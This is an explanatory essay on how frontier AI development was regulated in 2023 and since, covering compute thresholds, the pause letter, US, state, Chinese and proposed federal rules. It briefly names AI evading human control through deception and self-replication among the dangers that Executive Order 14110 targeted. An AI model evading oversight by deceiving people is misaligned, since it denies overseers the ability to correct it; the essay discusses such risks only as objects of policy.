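# The regulation of frontier AI development in 2023, and whether its weakness was a safety problem

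## Frontier AI in 2023 and the question at issue

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best models of its time. The term excludes systems that do one thing very well, such as playing Go. In 2023 the frontier consisted mainly of large language models, programs that learn to continue text. Most people encountered them as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. This definition is close to the one in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which helped bring the term into the policy debate, had also required that the model could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, a condition this definition leaves out.

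The companies that trained these models in 2023 worked under general law, a few new rules and their own voluntary promises. That spring, a public dispute began over whether these constraints were too weak, and whether this raised catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or economic collapse.

### The developers and GPT-4

Few organisations could build a frontier model. The UK government named OpenAI, DeepMind (part of Google) and Anthropic as examples. It estimated that the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and expected that to rise soon to hundreds of millions or even billions. Many more companies built products on models that others had trained. Here, "developer" means only a company that trains frontier models itself.

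Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training software corrects it after its mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, curated sets of examples to shape how it behaves. Pre-training uses nearly all the computation and gives the model most of its abilities, so the model has these before any customer uses it. In 2023, developers could not reliably predict which specific abilities a model would gain.

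OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray of the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4 followed in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Scores rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 48.1% to 67.0% on a set of short programming tasks. But both models ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and GPT-4 still made up facts.

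The same report marked a change in what outsiders could know, because OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. The company did disclose that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error at next-word prediction, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, though it added that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. OpenAI therefore knew roughly how good its model would be at the training task before the run finished, while legislators and rival scientists could not find out how large the run had been.

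### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error and in which direction to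 adjust it, which takes about twice as much work, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole training text.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24, FLOP.

The estimate is a simplification and needs adjusting in some cases. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, because it was small for the models they studied. Some models use only part of their network on each token, and for those only the active part counts. *Estimation*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, covers this case. It also covers developers who train on the same text several times and must multiply by the number of passes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains a trade-off that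 follows from the formula. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can use more parameters only by training on fewer tokens, or the reverse, so two quite different models can have the same training compute.

For GPT-4 the formula was no help, since OpenAI had published neither N nor D. Epoch AI went by the hardware instead. The method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the chips' peak speed, then scales the result down, because large training runs typically reach only 30% to 50% of that peak. For GPT-4, even the chips and the running time came from secondhand reports. The group's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. Taken literally, that puts GPT-4 anywhere from under 10^24 to over 6 × 10^26 FLOP. (On its list of the largest models the group uses the milder label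 "low-precision".)

With that caution, Epoch AI put four models from 2023 at 10^25 FLOP or more:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Precision of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | low |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | low |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | high |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | low |

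Only the Inflection figure comes directly from the company's announcement. Anthropic first appears on the list with Claude 3 Opus, and Meta with Llama 3.1-405B, both released in 2024.

Compute matters for regulation because it tracks capability fairly well and a developer can calculate it before training starts. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP for its AI Act. No known model of 2023 reached 10^26 FLOP, ten times that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

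A fixed threshold becomes outdated, though, as developers buy more compute and need less of it for the same result. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The UK government cited research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute requirement each year. At that pace, a level of performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about an eighth as much in 2026, well under the threshold.

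### Governance, regulation and promises

Governance covers every means of steering what developers do, including law, company policies, industry standards and pressure from staff or investors. Regulation is the part of governance that public authorities make and enforce.

A binding rule is a requirement that a court or public authority can enforce. It need not mention AI. A law against deceiving customers, for example, binds AI companies too. Legislatures often adopt rules years before those rules take effect, so a judgment about 2023 depends as much on a duty's starting date as on its wording.

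A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. But a company that breaks such a promise may also have misled its customers, in which case the law against deception can apply.

GPT-4 illustrates the difference between governance and regulation. Before the release, OpenAI had outside specialists red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously, and the company wrote that it was committed to independent auditing. These are acts of governance, and they become regulation only if some authority can require OpenAI to continue them when they get expensive. The same is true of a safety framework, a company's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

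### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, an open letter made the state of regulation front-page news. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. The letter also called for regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

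More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause when it was published (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirmed that Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, had also signed. The count eventually reached 31,810. Early on it included some people who had never signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the text had leaked before its embargo ended and that pranksters, or people with worse motives, had added names.

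The critics disagreed with one another. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose own paper the letter cites, argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI were already present and came from the people and companies deploying it. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They also shared some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. However, they rejected the letter's emphasis on imagined future minds.

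In an online discussion covered by VentureBeat, Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued against any pause. Ng thought the fears were unrealistic and the pause unworkable without government intervention, which he thought would do even more damage to competition and innovation.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Gebru and Bender statement, complained to Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute replied that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute. This was reasonable in principle, but OpenAI had kept secret how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have confidently set the threshold at GPT-4's level.

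Meyer (2023) noted the next day, in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded to the letter. No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second text, a single sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the chief executives of the three leading developers: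 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called for a licensing agency at a US Senate hearing two weeks earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence contains no proposal, which is presumably part of why so many people could sign it. An executive could sign in good faith and still oppose every rule on the pause letter's list. The signatures are good evidence that the people building frontier AI took the danger seriously, or wanted to appear to, but they hardly change the case for regulation.

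### Three claims

An argument that weak regulation made frontier AI more dangerous rests on three claims, and each can fail on its own:

1. Developers left alone spend too little on safety.
2. The constraints of 2023 did not make up the shortfall.
3. Further rules would have reduced risk by more than they cost.

A developer spends too little on safety when another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone, and the developer still has no good reason to spend it. This can happen when the harm is what economists call an external cost. If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, for example, most of the harm falls on people who never had a share in the profits. By this measure, a large safety budget can be too small, and a modest one can be enough if a serious accident would ruin the company or its customers insist on reliable products. Competition may weaken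 these incentives. The Future of Life Institute believed that the heads of the labs would themselves have liked a pause but felt pressure to keep up with rivals.

Whether the constraints of 2023 closed the gap is a narrower and more factual question. The answer depends on which rules were in force that year, who could enforce them, and how far companies kept their promises. Someone can be convinced that companies neglect safety when left alone and still think that the ordinary courts and a few commitments were enough to correct that neglect.

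The claim about further rules is the hardest to test. Write p for the chance of a catastrophe under the constraints of 2023, q for the chance under some further rule, H for the harm a catastrophe would do, and K for everything the rule costs, including useful products that arrive late and competitors that never start. The claim is then that

(p − q) × H > K

Suppose, for illustration, that H is $10 trillion and the rule lowers the chance from 1% to 0.9%. The rule is worth having if it costs less than $10 billion. Nobody has measured p or q, and there is no agreed H for human extinction. The answer also depends on the rule, because a six-month pause, a duty to submit to audits and a licence to train would each have their own q and K. A bad enough rule might even make q higher than p, for example if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones moved abroad.

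Ng's objections are almost entirely to this last claim, since they concern high costs and a small benefit. A person who shares them can agree that companies underspend on safety and that the law in 2023 did not correct this, and still conclude that not correcting it was the better choice. Later sections test the three claims against the evidence, starting with the US law that applied to developers.

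## Binding law in the United States

In 2023, no federal statute governed the training or release of frontier AI models. OpenAI did not need a licence to train GPT-4 or permission to release it. The company had no legal duty to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities or to tell the government that the model existed.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Two months later Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and other members of the Senate Commerce Committee introduced a milder bill on transparency and accountability. In their announcement, archived by Vote Smart, they promised protection that would not stifle the country's "competitive edge in AI". Neither plan became law. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, noted that members of Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills,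 and that the handful that passed were mostly parts of larger packages promoting research.

That left general law, some trade rules for chips and, from the end of October, an executive order whose main duty started in 2024.

### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban applied to ChatGPT from the day it was released. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

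In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had harmed people through its handling of personal data or through false statements that ChatGPT made about them. It also asked how OpenAI tested and adjusted its models, and about a bug that had exposed some customers' payment details that March. The FTC can ask a court to enforce such a demand. OpenAI therefore had to answer some of a federal agency's questions about safety in 2023, but only those the agency thought to ask, and only about possible injuries to consumers.

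For a first offence, the FTC could usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines (about $50,000 per violation in 2023) if the company later broke the order. But it had already made a few companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, starting with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Losing a model would harm a frontier developer far more than a fine would.

The law could in principle have supported action before any harm occurred, because it covers practices "likely" to cause injury. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT models, but the agency did not do so. To win, it would have had to persuade a court that a particular model was likely to injure consumers, at a time when even the developer could not reliably predict what the model would be able to do.

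Regulators still rely heavily on the same statute. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly sought records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. This investigation is closer to catastrophic risk than the 2023 inquiry was, but the legal question is again whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them.

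### Negligence and product liability

People can sue a developer for damages under state law if its carelessness injures them. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused their injury, and that courts award compensation for that kind of injury.

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

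B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that $2 million of testing would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident. P × L is then $10 million, and a developer that skips the tests is negligent. (Juries usually hear a vaguer instruction about what a reasonable person would do.)

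This is nearly the same comparison that defines underspending on safety. If courts could apply it perfectly and companies could always pay, negligence law would correct the underspending without a new regulator. In 2023, courts and companies were far from meeting these conditions. Nobody had a good estimate of P for a frontier model, and courts had no settled industry practice to compare a developer's conduct against. If a criminal used a model to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the criminal had caused the harm, although courts sometimes reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable. Courts can award damages only after the injury, and the company may owe far more than it owns, which is one reason liability can deter too little.

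The rule about foreseeability also gives developers an incentive not to look for dangers in their models. A developer that red-teams its model and writes down what it finds creates evidence that it knew of the danger. However, a claimant could argue that failing to look was itself careless.

In an early test involving a much smaller injury, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023 because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The dispute was partly over whether OpenAI had been negligent. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot could get facts wrong. Such a warning may be a fair answer to a user who reads a false sentence, but it would not help the victims of an epidemic, who would never have seen it.

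Product liability could help such victims more, because in many states a claimant has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. A product can be defective, for example, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But the claimant must first establish that the harm came from a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, after two readers relied on the book and needed liver transplants. A chatbot's answers are much like the contents of a book. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

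In 2023, a developer had some reason to fear the courts but no clear idea of what they would require. Legislators were still working on developers' liability three years later. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Chip export controls

The federal rules most relevant to large training runs in 2023 were export controls on chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement applied to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

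Nvidia's A100 could perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its transfer speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it fell under the rule. Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The bureau dropped the transfer-speed condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and its faster successor, the H800, under the rule. For most of the year, Chinese developers could therefore legally buy chips close to the best.

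The export controls placed a legal duty on chip sellers and left foreign developers short of chips. An American developer could buy as many chips as it could afford and train whatever it liked on them. The controls did little to constrain even a Chinese company that rented computing power from an American cloud provider, because the rule covered the export of chips and not their remote use.

### Executive Order 14110, step by step

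President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects from hiring to privacy. Most of it instructs federal agencies. In Section 4.2, the part that affected developers, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading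 human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse these tasks.

These companies had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

1. their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
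3. the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

For the third item, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on testing within 270 days. Until then, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. That wording apparently didn't require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would have had no results to report.

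The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Biden left it to the Commerce Secretary to define exactly which models and clusters counted. In the meantime three thresholds applied:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | more than 10^26 operations in training |
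| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 of them. Running at half its peak speed, the cluster would reach the threshold for general models, 10^26 operations, in 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

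The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because specialised models can become dangerous with much less computation. In 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3, ten times the threshold.

General-purpose models in 2023 were another matter. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released that July for anyone to download, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, its training compute was

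6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about 120 times below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 about 5 times below it and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the year, at half of it, so probably no company in 2023 had trained a general-purpose model large enough to report.

It also would not have had to report one that year. The Secretary had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the requirement. The White House announced the next day that Commerce had begun to compel reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it never completed the regulation.

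Even when fully in force, section 4.2 only required developers to give the government information. If a developer had reported that its new model gave testers real help with a pathogen, officials would have learned something potentially valuable that they had no routine way of learning in 2023. But the section gave them no power to delay the release, demand a fix or take the model off the market.

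### Did the president have the authority?

Biden based section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Truman and Eisenhower used it to put defence contracts first during the Korean War, and Trump used it to obtain ventilators during the Covid pandemic. A company that wilfully refuses to supply information under the act can be fined up to $10,000, and a person responsible can be jailed for up to a year.

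Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its purpose. The act exists to secure goods that the country's defence needs, and presidents have mostly used it when something physical was scarce, which AI was not. The act does allow the president to demand reports and inspect records, but Mehra read this as a supporting power that can be used only to carry out the act's main purpose. On that reading, collecting information to inform future AI regulation would serve an end that Congress had not approved. Mehra also thought that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political importance unless the law clearly says so.

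The best reply relies on the same clause on information, which lets the president gather information both to administer the act and to study whether the country's industry can support national defence. A survey of who is training the most capable models, and how well they guard the weights against theft, seems to be such a study. Congress also defined national defence in the act to include protecting critical infrastructure, which automated cyberattacks threaten.

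Mehra's description of the order's aims is also too broad for section 4.2. The quoted passages on bias, job losses and the labelling of AI content come from the order's general statement of principles, while the interim reporting list in section 4.2 covers weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-replication. Mehra also accepted that courts might well uphold a revised order that required AI companies to disclose security weaknesses as a defence against foreign adversaries.

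The reply is probably the stronger argument on the duty to report. It would have been much weaker if Biden had used the same act to set safety standards or license releases, because a power to gather information for a study does not extend that far. The government would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress to do more than collect information.

No court ruled on the matter, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting duty had lasted just under a year. Grok-3, the first model thought to have crossed the general threshold, came out in February 2025. But the order covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, so the government may have received useful reports about training runs in progress.

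### State laws since 2025

California's legislature tried a much stronger approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and the ability to shut a model down, and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics had complained that a fixed compute threshold might come to cover routine models and miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The same analysis found that later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency.

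California's SB 53 was the first to pass. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek civil penalties (TechBriefly, 2025).

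The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. That is far below the scale of mass deaths or economic collapse. The state laws require all the injuries or damage to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft left this condition out.

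Brookings described California's choice as one of disclosure over control, since the state does not limit what a model may be able to do. The law goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. These frameworks were promises in 2023 and are now partly binding in California, though companies still write them and can revise them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin. For companies of this size, the embarrassment of a public case probably matters more than the fine.

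New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 but which does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan identified California and New York as the first states to impose such duties on developers of frontier models. Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, modelled on the other two, and KPMG (2026) suggested that the three could become a national standard in practice. That seems plausible, since a developer that publishes a framework for California has already done most of the work needed to comply with Illinois's law.

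The future of state frontier AI laws is uncertain because the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override, or preempt, one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states were nonetheless converging on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

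### Federal law at the end of 2026

The United States still has no federal statute on the training or release of frontier models. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which concentrates on cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies are to run classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government 30 days to examine the model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

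The review is voluntary, and the order creates no licence. The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. Biden's order was stricter in that section 4.2 made reports compulsory, but the new review lets officials test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its own tests. That same June, the government also acted without a developer's consent when it made Anthropic suspend access to models with advanced cyber abilities.

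Pressure for a statute has grown quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traced the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate to ask for safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

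Preemption was the main obstacle to agreement. In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

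Other proposals were narrower. On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The House Science Committee had already approved a bill to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But in mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether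 senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

The proposals became much stricter after the election. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Trahan has also published a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

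Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three on December 4. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance:

| Bill | Stage on December 4, 2026 | Who tests the models | Main federal control |
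|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft, sponsors from both parties | government evaluators inside the companies | binding safety standards, with power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | introduced in the Senate | independent organisations | a licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | revised text, no formal Republican sponsor | independent organisations | power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |

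The SAFE AI Act would also apply earlier in development than the other two. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues observed that these powers would, in effect, let the government ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would remove some of the doubt that surrounded tort claims in 2023.

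However, most of the bill's duties would not start until 18 months after enactment, six times the delay in Biden's order. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. The sponsors have very little time to pass the bill, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

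## Binding law in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In 2023, Chinese officials could keep a dangerous model off the market by withholding approval if the developer meant to offer it to the Chinese public, whereas American officials would have had to persuade a court. The European Union had no AI law in force that year, but Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to get ChatGPT switched off in Italy for four weeks. The British government decided against new legislation.

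### China

China's first AI rules of 2023 took effect on January 10 and covered "deep synthesis", the use of machine learning to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Companies offering such tools had to verify their users' identities and visibly label content that might mislead the public, such as a swapped face or a cloned voice. The labelling duty already applied to chatbots and other programs that write like a person.

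Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, then issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* called them the country's first binding regulation on generative AI, which is true only if one excludes the deep-synthesis rules.

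The Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including those that other companies reach through a programming interface. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, according to the translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought this might also exempt products sold only to businesses.

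Most of the duties concern what the service generates. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. They must also take steps against discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and respect intellectual property. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report it to the authorities.

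Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment, under rules that the government wrote in 2018 for services such as microblogs and livestreams, and file a description of their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, regulators used these two duties as a licence, although the filing is formally only a notification, which the 2022 rules on algorithms allow up to ten working days after launch. Baidu had offered its chatbot Ernie to a limited group of users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on August 31, after the government approved it.

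The approval process had little to do with catastrophic risk. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, concluded that the Measures mainly target the safety of information content. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, such as subversive content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. The standard mentions biological weapons, self-replication and the deception of humans only as dangers that developers should pay attention to. A model could therefore pass the assessment without anyone measuring how much it would help someone make a pathogen.

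Chinese officials still had more power over a finished product than officials anywhere else. They could keep a chatbot from the public and demand an explanation of its training data. They could also suspend the service in serious cases or if the provider refused to correct a violation. If a foreign service broke the rules, they could arrange technical measures against it. The government had first planned stronger powers. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the agencies dropped the April draft's provision on fines and its requirement to retrain a model within three months so that it would not generate the same illegal content again.

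The Measures gave nobody the power to stop a training run. A Chinese developer could train a model of any size and use it internally without an assessment. It was unclear whether the Measures covered publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services and a downloadable file is not obviously a service. Alibaba published the weights of a small model, Qwen-7B, in early August 2023, about six weeks before it opened its chatbot to the Chinese public.

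The Chinese government probably hardly needs a written power to stop a company from doing something, so the formal exemption for research matters less than it would in Europe. But officials have to know about a danger before they can act on it, and the Measures did not require developers to look for dangers of this kind.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

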